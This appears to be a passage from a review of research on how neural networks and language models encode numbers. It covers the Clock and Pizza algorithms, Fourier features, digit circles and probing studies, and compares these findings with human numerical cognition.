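A simpler network helps explain why the arrangement of embeddings matters. It adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the total to a decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose it has learned that 6 + 8 = 14, and the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same total as those of 6 and 8. The decoder then receives the same input for 5 + 9 and must answer 14, even if that sum was not in the training data. For ordinary addition, all such totals match when the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line. With the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues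 found that this line emerged reliably only when training covered more than about 40% of the possible sums. The same kind of network learned a circle for modular addition, so a circle is a natural result of a task that wraps around. Ordinary addition can produce something closer to a number line, though not a compressed one.

### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one of these networks uses its circles. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it answered nearly all the others correctly. Later papers call the network's method the Clock algorithm.

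The network places each number n at the angle wn on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. To add a and b, it has to find the point at angle wa + wb, which means rotating the point for a by the angle wb. The point for a is cos(wa) steps to the right and sin(wa) steps up. Rotating by wb turns a step right into (cos(wb), sin(wb)) and a step up into (−sin(wb), cos(wb)). Adding the two contributions gives the angle-addition identities:

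- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c and a + b are equal or differ by a multiple of 113. Whole turns do not change a position on the circle, so the network needs no extra step to reduce the sum modulo 113.

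The sum 7 + 8 modulo 10 shows the arithmetic with easier numbers. Each step around the circle is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their coordinates are (−0.309, −0.951) and (0.309, −0.951). The identities give:

- cosine: (−0.309 × 0.309) − (−0.951 × −0.951) = −1
- sine: (−0.951 × 0.309) + (−0.309 × −0.951) = 0

The point (−1, 0) is at 180 degrees, the position of 5. The answer 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 each score 0.81, and 0, on the opposite side, scores −1.

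With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Numbers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another. If all five circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.59.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on these circles. Each of the five circles has a cosine and a sine, so the output layer should need only ten directions in the MLP's activity. Keeping only those ten directions halved the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing them made the network perform worse than guessing evenly among all 113 answers. These results meet the "same code in use" standard for a network.

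Researchers later found the same method in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes periodic features and angle-addition identities in an image-generating network that receives the numbers as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the method to multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can therefore multiply by rotation if it arranges the numbers by exponent. Earlier researchers had analysed these networks with the numbers in counting order and found no simple pattern, which shows that researchers can miss circles if they assume the wrong order.

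### The Pizza algorithm

The angle-addition identities multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies what it reads from each token by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and removed this ability from some of them by holding their attention weights constant. The networks with constant weights still learned circles and gave the right answers, but they used a different method.

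In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the points for the two numbers, which usually gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre. On the circle of period 10, some of the averages are:

| Sum | Answer modulo 10 | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 5 | 270° | 0.95 |
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 90° | 0.95 |
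| 6 + 9 | 5 | 270° | 0.59 |
| 1 + 4 | 5 | 90° | 0.59 |
| 2 + 7 | 9 | none | 0 |
| 3 + 8 | 1 | none | 0 |

Doubling the direction gives the answer, since twice 90 and twice 270 degrees both lead to 180 degrees, the position of 5. The network can approximate the doubling because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and an MLP can easily compute absolute values. The score for an answer c is then approximately:

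|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock score. The first factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, where their average falls at the centre and has no direction. A Pizza network with only this circle could not distinguish 2 + 7 from 3 + 8. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. In one network that Zhong and colleagues examined, accuracy was 33% with a single circle and 91% with three.

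The extra factor also distinguishes the two algorithms. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in that network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They then compared networks with different attention strengths and found a fairly sharp shift from favouring the Pizza to favouring the Clock as attention grew stronger.

Clock and Pizza networks can have the same circular embeddings and give the same answers, so neither the distances between embeddings nor accuracy can distinguish them. This illustrates Marr's point that one representation allows several algorithms.

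Even networks that learn modular addition do not always arrange numbers in circles. Among the one-layer transformers that solved the task, 34% had embeddings that met the study's strict definition of circular. With two, three or four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The experiment deliberately included networks with weakened attention, so these percentages do not show how common circles are in ordinary networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the number of frequencies also varies. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight in their transformers, while one-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers.

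### What a spike at period T means

Language models mostly add numbers that do not wrap around, so the task itself gives them no obvious reason to use circles. To look for circles anyway, researchers apply the discrete Fourier transform to the embeddings of the number tokens. They take one of the values in the embedding and list it for every number from 0 to N − 1. The transform measures how closely this list, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, follows a wave of each period T:

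power at T = (1/N) × [(Σ xₙ cos(2πn/T))² + (Σ xₙ sin(2πn/T))²]

Suppose the value is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and N is 4. The cosine wave of period 2 has the same values, 1, −1, 1, −1, so every product is 1 and the sum is 4. The cosine wave of period 4 is 1, 0, −1, 0, so the products sum to zero, as do those for the sine wave of period 4. The list therefore has power at period 2 and none at period 4.

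Researchers add up the power over all the values in the embedding and plot the total for each period. Fu and colleagues define a spike at period T as a visible peak compared with the neighbouring frequencies. A spike means that numbers with different remainders when divided by T have different embeddings on average, though a probe may still be unable to read the remainder.

Spikes often come in groups. If a value depends only on a number's last digit, its list repeats every ten numbers. Any such list is a constant plus waves of periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, because these waves fit a whole number of times into ten. A spike at 2.5 can therefore be one part of a code for the last digit, and need not mean that the model divides numbers by 2.5.

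### Approximate size and exact remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Other pretrained models had similar spikes. The researchers then trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of two numbers up to 260, written as requests such as "Put together 15 and 93". It answered 99.74% of new sums correctly.

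To follow the calculation, they converted the output of each attention module and MLP into scores for the possible answers. Some modules raised the scores of all numbers near the right answer, 108. Others raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, which leave no remainder when divided by 2.

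These patterns correspond to waves of different lengths. A long wave gives a number's approximate size but barely distinguishes neighbouring numbers. For example, if a wave of period 520 peaks at 108, its value at 109 is still 0.9999 of the maximum. A wave of period 2 separates 108 from 109 as sharply as possible but cannot separate 108 from 110 or 500. An approximate size of 108 and a last digit of 8 leave only one plausible answer.

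Zhou and colleagues tested this account by removing long or short waves from the modules' outputs. They counted waves with periods below 10.4 as short, or high-frequency, which included all the waves for last digit and parity.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% correct | 99.7% correct | 99.7% correct |
| Long (low-frequency) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
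| Short (high-frequency) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model often missed by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer while attention mainly finds its remainders. But the MLPs must carry some of the same information as attention, because removing short waves from both was much worse than removing them from attention alone, even though removing them from the MLPs alone did little harm.

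GPT-2-XL did not develop the short waves when trained from scratch on the same sums. It answered 94.4% of them correctly, and its errors were never larger than 2. It had learned to estimate the answers very well without a separate way of determining the last digit.

The smaller GPT-2, trained from scratch, answered 54% of new sums correctly. With number embeddings copied from the pretrained model and kept fixed, it reached 100% in all five repetitions. The pretrained embeddings clearly make addition easier to learn, probably because of their periodic part, but they also contain information about size and anything else learned in pretraining. A stricter test would have copied the embeddings with the short waves removed.

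Zhou and colleagues could examine only the answers of commercial models. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made mistakes on these sums, they were always off by a multiple of 10. A model that computes remainders well but estimates size poorly would make such errors. But so would a person who adds column by column and forgets to carry, so these errors alone are weak evidence that the models use waves.

### A circle for each digit

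Waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 can encode a number's last digit but not its other digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed that models also have separate circles for tens and hundreds. They started from the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding four to eight numbers. About 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. If the correct answer was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834.

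The model also compared numbers differently from people. Given two numbers that differed in just one digit, it chose the wrong one as larger 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. A mental number line predicts far fewer mistakes for the hundreds, because those pairs are at least 100 apart.

Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit of a number, to place that digit on a circle of ten positions. For 375, the three probes should point to 3, 7 and 5. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The two models split numbers into tokens differently, so the digit code does not simply copy the way the text is divided. For most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. A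 single probe that placed the whole number on a circle of 2,000 positions was correct less than 1% of the time.

A separate circle for each digit could produce these results, but so could smooth waves. On a circle of period 100, the numbers 340 to 349 spread over 32.4 degrees. The ten positions for the tens digit are 36 degrees apart, and the probe outputs the digit whose position is nearest. After a small rotation, all ten numbers would be nearest to the position for 4. A wave of period 100 could therefore give a perfect score for the tens digit without a separate circle for that digit. A wave of period 1,000 could do the same for the hundreds digit, with much less room for noise. The digit circles and the Fourier features may therefore be the same code.

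Levy and Geva also changed digits inside Llama 3 8B as it processed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". They reversed the two directions that the probe uses for one digit, which moves that digit to the opposite side of the circle. Changing the tens digit of 375 this way should make the model answer 325. The answer was exactly right for 15% of the changes to hundreds, 10% for tens and 15% for units, and about half of the answers were at least close. A similar change based on a linear probe worked less than 1% of the time.

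The circles therefore affect the answer but do not control it alone. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the number in other forms, or may have already passed on some of the information before they intervened. They also had to enlarge the reversed digit by a factor of 19, so the intervention was much stronger than a normal change of digit.

### The same waves in several model families

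Earlier probes had recovered numbers only approximately from language models. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that this imprecision came from the probes rather than from the models' own number codes. They examined embeddings from Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters.

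A model has only one embedding for 437, so the researchers had to test each probe on numbers left out of its training. They compared probes based on a straight line, a logarithmic curve, binary digits, and a set of sine and cosine waves. The wave values for 437 can be calculated in advance, and the wave probe learns from other numbers how embeddings represent such values. It identified almost every number exactly in nearly all the models and did better than the other three probes. It scored zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings, so its accuracy on the original embeddings reflected real structure in them.

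OLMo 2 32B was the exception, as its embeddings showed little regular wave structure and the probe did poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so wave-like embeddings are not necessary for accurate arithmetic. The model may still build circles in later layers, but the study did not test this.

Kadlčík and colleagues then asked whether badly represented numbers cause mistakes. In OLMo 2 13B, 41% of the wrong additions included a number that the probe could not identify, but in Llama 3 8B none of the wrong subtractions did. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often such numbers appear in all the problems, including those the model got right. For example, if the probe failed on 20% of numbers, 36% of random pairs would include at least one of them.

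A direct intervention gave better evidence. The probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999 in the smallest Llama 3 model. The researchers adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers to fit the pattern of the others. The error rate on problems involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. Four numbers are a very small sample, but both changes were in the predicted direction.

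In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, a larger team including the same researchers found waves beyond the embeddings. A new wave probe read numbers from the hidden states of six models as they processed ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. It was over 90% accurate in most cases, but less accurate in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. Probes trained only on sums did poorly on ordinary text, so findings from earlier studies that used only sums may not apply to it.

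The team also found that eight models shared the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which all the models agreed, so the agreement is less remarkable than it sounds. The study excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, so it did not explain why OLMo 2 32B is different.

Zhou and colleagues had seen GPT-2-XL approach the right answer gradually, layer by layer. The new probe complicates that account, because it could read the result of an addition much earlier in the models it was tested on. The answer may be present before a method that relies on the model's output scores can detect it.

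### Why 2, 5 and 10, and what people notice

The last digit of a number determines its remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10, because 10 is 2 × 5. For example, 37 and 5,837 are both odd, and both leave 2 when divided by 5 and 7 when divided by 10. Other remainders depend on the rest of the number too, so 37 leaves 2 when divided by 7, while 47 leaves 5. A model that reads decimal numbers can therefore get the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 from the last digit, but the remainder for 7 requires the whole number.

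The same three remainders are useful for decimal answers. In 37 + 47, the final 4 depends only on the two 7s. Parity and the remainder on division by 5 together identify the last digit. For example, 4 is the only even digit that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Levy and Geva suggest that models learn to use base 10 because so much of their training text depends on decimal digits. They also point out that representing digits separately protects against small errors. If a model represents 120 as a single quantity, a 1% error can turn it into 121, but a 1% error in a single digit is too small to turn it into a different digit.

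People notice some of these remainders too. Adults group numbers by parity even when a task does not require it, as the similarity judgements and colour experiments showed. This closely matches the models, because a circle of period 2 has only two occupied points, which is equivalent to labelling each number "odd" or "even".

People also use the last digit when they compare two-digit numbers and when they do written sums. But the distance effect shows that they don't compare digits by their positions on a circle of period 10.

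Remainders on division by 5 have no obvious place in everyday thinking. People recognise multiples of 5 by their endings and use them to count money and minutes, but they have no common word for numbers that leave a remainder of 2, such as 2, 7, 12 and 17. These numbers share a single point on a model's circle of period 5.

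## Human distance and similarity tests applied to language models, 2023 to 2026

Some researchers took effects found in human experiments and looked for them in language models. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, GPT-2, BART and T5, which are tiny by current standards, with 110 to 140 million parameters each. They gave each model the numbers 1 to 9 as digits, lower-case words and capitalised words, and recorded the hidden states at all 12 layers.

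In place of response times, Shah and colleagues relied on the assumption that Hu and colleagues later adopted, that people are slower to compare numbers whose vectors have a higher cosine similarity. They rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve for each effect. They also used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items so that the distances between them match a table of dissimilarities as closely as possible. Here it placed the nine numbers on a single line, and the researchers correlated the positions with the logarithms of the numbers. Averaged over models and layers, the results were:

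| Measure | Lower-case words | Capitalised words | Digits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance effect (share of variation explained) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Size effect (share of variation explained) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Ratio effect (share of variation explained) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with a log-compressed line | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that models show human-like distance and ratio effects in every format, but a size effect only for digits. They suggested that the mental number line is latent in the statistics of language, so people could learn it without dedicated brain circuitry. They did not claim that the models process numbers as people do.

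### What the fits can show

High scores on these measures are easier to get than they seem. For the distance effect, the researchers averaged the similarities of all pairs with the same difference, which leaves eight data points. If similarity falls steadily with distance along a line, an evenly spaced line would score 1.00 and a log-compressed line 0.99, so this measure cannot distinguish them.

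The test of the size effect has a more serious problem. It requires comparing pairs that are the same distance apart, but Shah and colleagues grouped pairs by their smaller number and averaged the similarities in each group. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 are 4.5 apart on average, but the group for 8 contains only the pair 8 and 9, which are 1 apart. Average similarity therefore rises with the smaller number even if the number line is not compressed. Under the same assumption as before, an evenly spaced line would score a perfect 1.00 and a log-compressed line 0.88.

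The ratio fit is only slightly more informative. Across the 36 pairs, the logarithm of the ratio explains 73% of the variation in plain numerical distance, so even an uncompressed line would appear to have a substantial ratio effect. Multidimensional scaling gives the clearest result, which is not favourable to the number line. Evenly spaced positions from 1 to 9 correlate at 0.95 with their logarithms, while the best combination of model and format, GPT-2 with digits, reached 0.83. On the lines recovered from the models, 2 tended to be too far from 1, and 9 too far from 8. Shah and colleagues point out that 9 has a special role in prices, which could affect how it appears in text.

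The study shows that digits close in value have similar vectors on average, a pattern that was strongest in the first layer and weakest in the last. Larger versions of the six models, with 335 to 406 million parameters, scored slightly lower on average than the small ones for all three effects. *Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?* reports a similar trend across layers using a different measure, with number order clearest in the early layers and weaker later. In Llama 3.1, it links the decline to the model's use of context and its preparation to predict the next token.

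### Do similar vectors mean slow comparisons?

Researchers can check the assumption behind these tests directly by comparing vectors with people's response times. Anceresi, Zdanowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations*. They used fastText, a program that gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear around it, trained on about 11 billion words of Italian. They asked 55 Italian students to choose the larger of two digits or two number words. They excluded 1 and 6 from the analysis because the Italian words *uno* and *sei* have other common meanings, which left 21 pairs.

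Students were slower when the vectors were more similar, as the assumption requires. The distances between vectors also predicted response times better than the numerical differences did. On a standard measure of model fit, the evidence favoured the vectors by about 100 to 1 for digits and about 50 to 1 for number words. The vectors had no clear advantage in predicting which digit comparisons people got wrong.

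This supports the link between similarity and speed, at least for fastText. But the vectors were compared with the plain difference between two numbers, and people's response times depend more on the ratio, so any measure with some compression might have predicted them better than the difference did. Anceresi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xueying Ren and Melissa Libertus in which the ratio predicted comparisons of number words better than text-derived vectors did, and the vectors did not predict comparisons of digits at all. That study used an older method and a collection of only about 10 million words, which may explain why its results differed.

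Even a reliable link would not show that models have a mental number line. The Discrete Semantic System account attributes people's distance effect for digits to learned associations between symbols, and text-derived vectors record associations of that kind. Anceresi and colleagues see their findings as close to this account. In *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, Rinaldi and Marelli (2020) found that the use of number words depends on numerical ratio in many languages. They proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that an approximate number system shapes how people talk about numbers. A model could therefore pick up traces of a human number line from text without using one to compare numbers.

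Some tests use a model's choices as evidence instead of cosine similarity. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on sequences from randomly generated programs, with no human language. They then showed it pairs of three-digit numbers with the larger one identified. After 8,192 examples, the model chose correctly 97% of the time when the smaller number was half the larger, but only 68% of the time when it was 14/15 of the larger. Cacioli also found that a Llama model made fewer mistakes when the numbers were further apart in ratio, although the effect was weak in Mistral.

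A model could produce almost the same figures, which resemble the human ratio effect, by comparing only first digits and guessing when they match. When one three-digit number is twice another, the larger number always has the larger first digit, so this strategy would score 100%. At a ratio of 14/15, the first digits are often equal, and the strategy would score about 68%, assuming the numbers are spread evenly over the three-digit range. Choices that depend on ratio can therefore come from a system that has no representation of magnitude beyond the first digit.

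### The numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks

Shah and colleagues presented numbers on their own. Hu and colleagues used the same cosine measure but put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, parity and prime numbers. They wrote five sentences for each task, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" for quantity. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, which had further training on mathematical text. Most of the results come from hidden states three quarters of the way through each model.

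The distance and ratio fits were nearly perfect in BERT and Qwen2.5-Math across the tasks, excluding parity and prime numbers, which Hu and colleagues analysed separately. The size effect was stable in BERT but not in Qwen2.5-Math. In Qwen2.5-Math, the effect appeared when a sentence called for a larger number or the next number, but not for a smaller number or the previous one. The researchers suggest that this model gives more weight to the logic of each task than to general magnitude.

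The sentences themselves could also strengthen the similarity between neighbours and change how it varies with size. In "The number after two is three", the model processes "two" before "three", so its hidden state for 3 may contain information about 2. Sentences about the previous number mention 4 before 3 instead. Hu and colleagues also grouped pairs by their smaller number, so their size measure has the same flaw as the one Shah and colleagues used.

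They then looked for separate directions in Qwen2.5-Math's hidden states. One direction followed magnitude, and another ran from the average vector for even numbers to the average for odd numbers. These two directions were nearly perpendicular, at 88.8 degrees. The direction that separated primes from composites was 68.8 degrees from the magnitude direction.

The choice of numbers makes these angles less surprising. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 average 5, and so do the even numbers, so parity is uncorrelated with magnitude in this range. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 average 4.25, while the composites 4, 6, 8 and 9 average 6.75, so a direction separating the two groups should partly align with the magnitude direction. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually within a degree or two of a right angle.

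It is less clear whether the parity direction reflects how the model represents the numbers themselves. The parity sentences include wording such as "The set of odd numbers includes three". Because "odd" comes before "three", the hidden state at "three" could separate odd from even numbers by retaining information from the earlier word. A better test would use sentences that don't mention parity. Shepard and colleagues' participants, by contrast, grouped digits by parity when asked only how similar the digits were.

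Hu and colleagues tested whether tasks use separate directions by measuring how much of the variation in one task lay along the main directions of another. This overlap was usually below 0.2, but reached 0.36 to 0.42 for the next-number and previous-number tasks. They then tested whether the numbers keep their arrangement across tasks, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of directions in two sets of vectors that rise and fall together. The correlations were typically between 0.80 and 0.90.

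Canonical correlations can be high by chance when there are few items. Each task had about 45 vectors, from five sentences for each of nine numbers. If the analysis kept 20 directions from each task, two unrelated sets of vectors would have an average squared correlation of about 0.45. Hu and colleagues do not report a chance level for this analysis, but they do for Procrustes analysis, which rotates, shifts and rescales one arrangement to fit another and measures the remaining mismatch. The mismatch between tasks averaged 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. This is stronger evidence for a shared arrangement, but it compares tasks within models, not models with people.

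### Asking models how similar two numbers are

Researchers can also ask a model for its judgement, even when they can't examine its hidden states. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Rating each pair in both orders took a million prompts per model.

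The researchers compared the ratings with two theoretical distances. One was a psychological distance based on logarithms:

distance = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|)

Apart from a tiny constant added to handle zero, this equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The corresponding similarity is that ratio. The other was the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the fewest character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. For example, 231 becomes 331 with one replacement, even though the numbers are 100 apart.

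They then looked for the weighted sum of the two similarities that best matched the ratings. They repeated the test with each number written inside int() or str(), which programmers use to mark a value as a whole number or as a string of characters. The average shares of variation explained were:

| Prompt | Both together | Logarithmic distance alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
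| int() | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| str() | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

For plain numbers, the combined figure for logarithmic distance and edit distance was 0.726, so adding edit distance explained another 12% of the variation. Replacing logarithmic distance with the plain difference reduced the combined figure to 0.567. The ratings therefore fit a compressed scale better than a linear one, which the fits by Shah and colleagues could not establish. As expected, the int() prompt increased the influence of numerical distance and the str() prompt increased that of edit distance, but neither removed the influence of the other distance.

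Three of the models also rated the similarity of numbers written in base 4 and base 8. In base 4, each place is worth four times the one to its right, so 10 means four. For Llama 3.1 70B, logarithmic distance explained 78% of the variation in ratings in base 10 but only 34% in base 4, while the share explained by edit distance rose from 11% to 37%. Marjieh and colleagues take this as evidence that models compare digit strings even in unfamiliar bases. However, the models may rely on the digits because they cannot easily work out the values of numbers such as 33213, which is 999 in base 10.

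Separate linear probes could predict logarithmic distance and edit distance from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state just before it gave its rating. On pairs of numbers below 500, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.65 with edit distance. The researchers did not test whether changing this information in the hidden state would change the ratings.

### Choosing the wrong test tube

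Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether edit distance can lead to practical mistakes. They asked the models to choose which of two test tubes was closer to a needed chemical concentration. For a target of 331 parts per million, the choices might be 231 and 357. The correct choice is 357, but 231 shares more digits with the target.

| Pair | Difference | Smaller divided by larger | Edit distance | Angle on a circle of period 10 |
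|---|---|---|---|---|
| 331 and 357 | 26 | 0.93 | 2 | 144° |
| 331 and 231 | 100 | 0.70 | 1 | 0° |
| 331 and 332 | 1 | 0.997 | 1 | 36° |

Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 36.9% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47.0% of the time with five-digit numbers. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong 11.4% and 19.0% of the time, and GPT-4o was wrong 0.02% and 0.41% of the time.

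The ratings did not predict these mistakes well. Edit distance alone explained about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11% in Llama 3.1 70B's, yet Llama made far more errors. Shared digits apparently raise GPT-4o's similarity ratings but do not affect its choice of the closest concentration. Similarity ratings can therefore show which relations influence a model's ratings without showing how it compares numbers in another task.

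Edit distance could explain the wrong choices, but so could the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 that researchers have found inside language models. In every test, the tempting answer differed from the target only in its first digit, so the two numbers had the same last digit and shared a point on each circle. A model that relied too much on those circles would therefore also confuse 331 with 231. The pair 331 and 332 could help distinguish the two explanations, because its edit distance is also 1 but the numbers are at different points on the circle of period 10. Marjieh and colleagues did not include circular distances in their analysis.

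They did not ask people to rate the same pairs either. Their human baseline is a formula based on earlier research, mostly about how well people tell quantities apart. If people were asked how similar 331 and 231 are, they might also notice the shared digits, especially if the question didn't say what kind of similarity matters. Without human ratings of these pairs, the influence of edit distance is not clear evidence of a difference between people and models.

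All six models date from 2024. Marjieh and colleagues left reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, for future research. GPT-4o's results show that not all models at the time made the test-tube error, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may not make it either.

### Extra distance at 10 and 100

Written form can also affect a model's internal distances. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether models put extra distance between numbers with different numbers of digits. The idea comes from research on categorical perception, people's tendency to distinguish two stimuli more easily when the stimuli belong to different categories. For example, people hear a change in a speech sound more easily when it turns one consonant into another than when an equal change leaves the consonant the same.

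Cacioli extracted hidden states for the numbers 4 to 20 from six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Under one theory, the numbers lie on a logarithmic line. Under the other, the distance between a one-digit and a two-digit number is the logarithmic distance plus 1, so 9 is about as far from 10 as it is from 27 under the first theory.

The theory with the extra distance fitted better in every model, at every layer in the main analysis. Rank correlation improved by 0.02 to 0.09 on average, but by 0.16 to 0.48 at the boundary between 99 and 100. It did not improve at an arbitrary boundary of 15, and improved only slightly at 150. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers, whereas on a logarithmic line it would be about the same length.

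Differences in the number of tokens can't fully explain this. Llama 3 represents 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each, yet its hidden states had extra distance at both boundaries, and its improvement at 100 was one of the largest. Llama may have learned during training that numbers of different lengths appear in different contexts. When Cacioli gave the models made-up words such as "glorp" and explained their order, an arbitrary boundary produced an improvement of at most 0.02.

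Cacioli also tested temperatures, using 22°C as the boundary between cold and hot. The models' hidden states showed no extra distance between temperatures on either side of it. This suggests that a change in written form matters more than a change in meaning. But "hot" has no exact starting point, and the temperatures ran from −20 to 100, so they also crossed boundaries where the number of digits changes.

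The extra distance was somewhat related to the models' answers. Four models chose the larger number at least 99.9% of the time, so Cacioli could not compare their error rates and instead measured confidence by the gap between the scores for the two possible answers. This gap is a better substitute for reaction time than cosine similarity because it comes from the comparison itself. In five of the six models, the gap was larger for pairs that crossed the boundary at 10 than for pairs the same logarithmic distance apart on one side of it. In Llama, the gap averaged 8.39 for pairs that crossed the boundary and 7.77 for pairs that did not.

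Cacioli then shifted Llama's hidden states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. The shift had the most effect at layer 5, where it changed the model's confidence by 0.62, compared with 0.009 for shifts in random directions. At layer 16, where the extra distance was much clearer, the change was only 0.02. Cacioli ran this test on only one model.

Cacioli relates the extra distance to the jumps in people's response times at decade boundaries, but the number of digits doesn't change at those boundaries. A closer comparison would test people and models on the same pairs of numbers, including some that cross a decade boundary but have the same number of digits.

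### Word vectors, ratings and brain scans

A few studies have directly compared vectors from text with people's judgements and brain activity. Debray, Valerio and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Neural Representation of Elementary Math Concepts*, scanned 18 adults while they judged how similar mathematical words are in meaning. The 15 words named the integers from zero to six, the fractions half, third and fourth, and five shapes from segment to hexagon. The researchers asked whether people link words that involve the same number, such as "three" and "triangle".

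The participants' ratings showed these links. The researchers then used GloVe, which builds a fixed vector for each word from counts of the words that occur near it. Distances between the GloVe vectors explained about 60% of the variation in people's ratings. That figure may be too high, because the reported statistics imply that the analysis counted every pair twice and included each word's similarity to itself.

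GloVe distances matched the brain scans less closely. They predicted the differences between activity patterns in parts of the temporal and frontal lobes, but the average coefficients were only 0.02 to 0.05. The abstract also mentions parietal regions, although the detailed results list only temporal and frontal ones. The discrepancy matters because researchers most often connect numerical magnitude with the intraparietal sulcus, which is in the parietal lobe.

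Debray and colleagues found that activity patterns in the brain regions they examined differed between integers, fractions and shapes. They found no direct match by magnitude, such as especially similar patterns for "three" and "triangle", but with 18 participants and small effects, the study could have missed such a match. GloVe may have done better because it captures many other relations between the words, including which type of concept they name. Its success therefore doesn't show that text and the brain share a number line.

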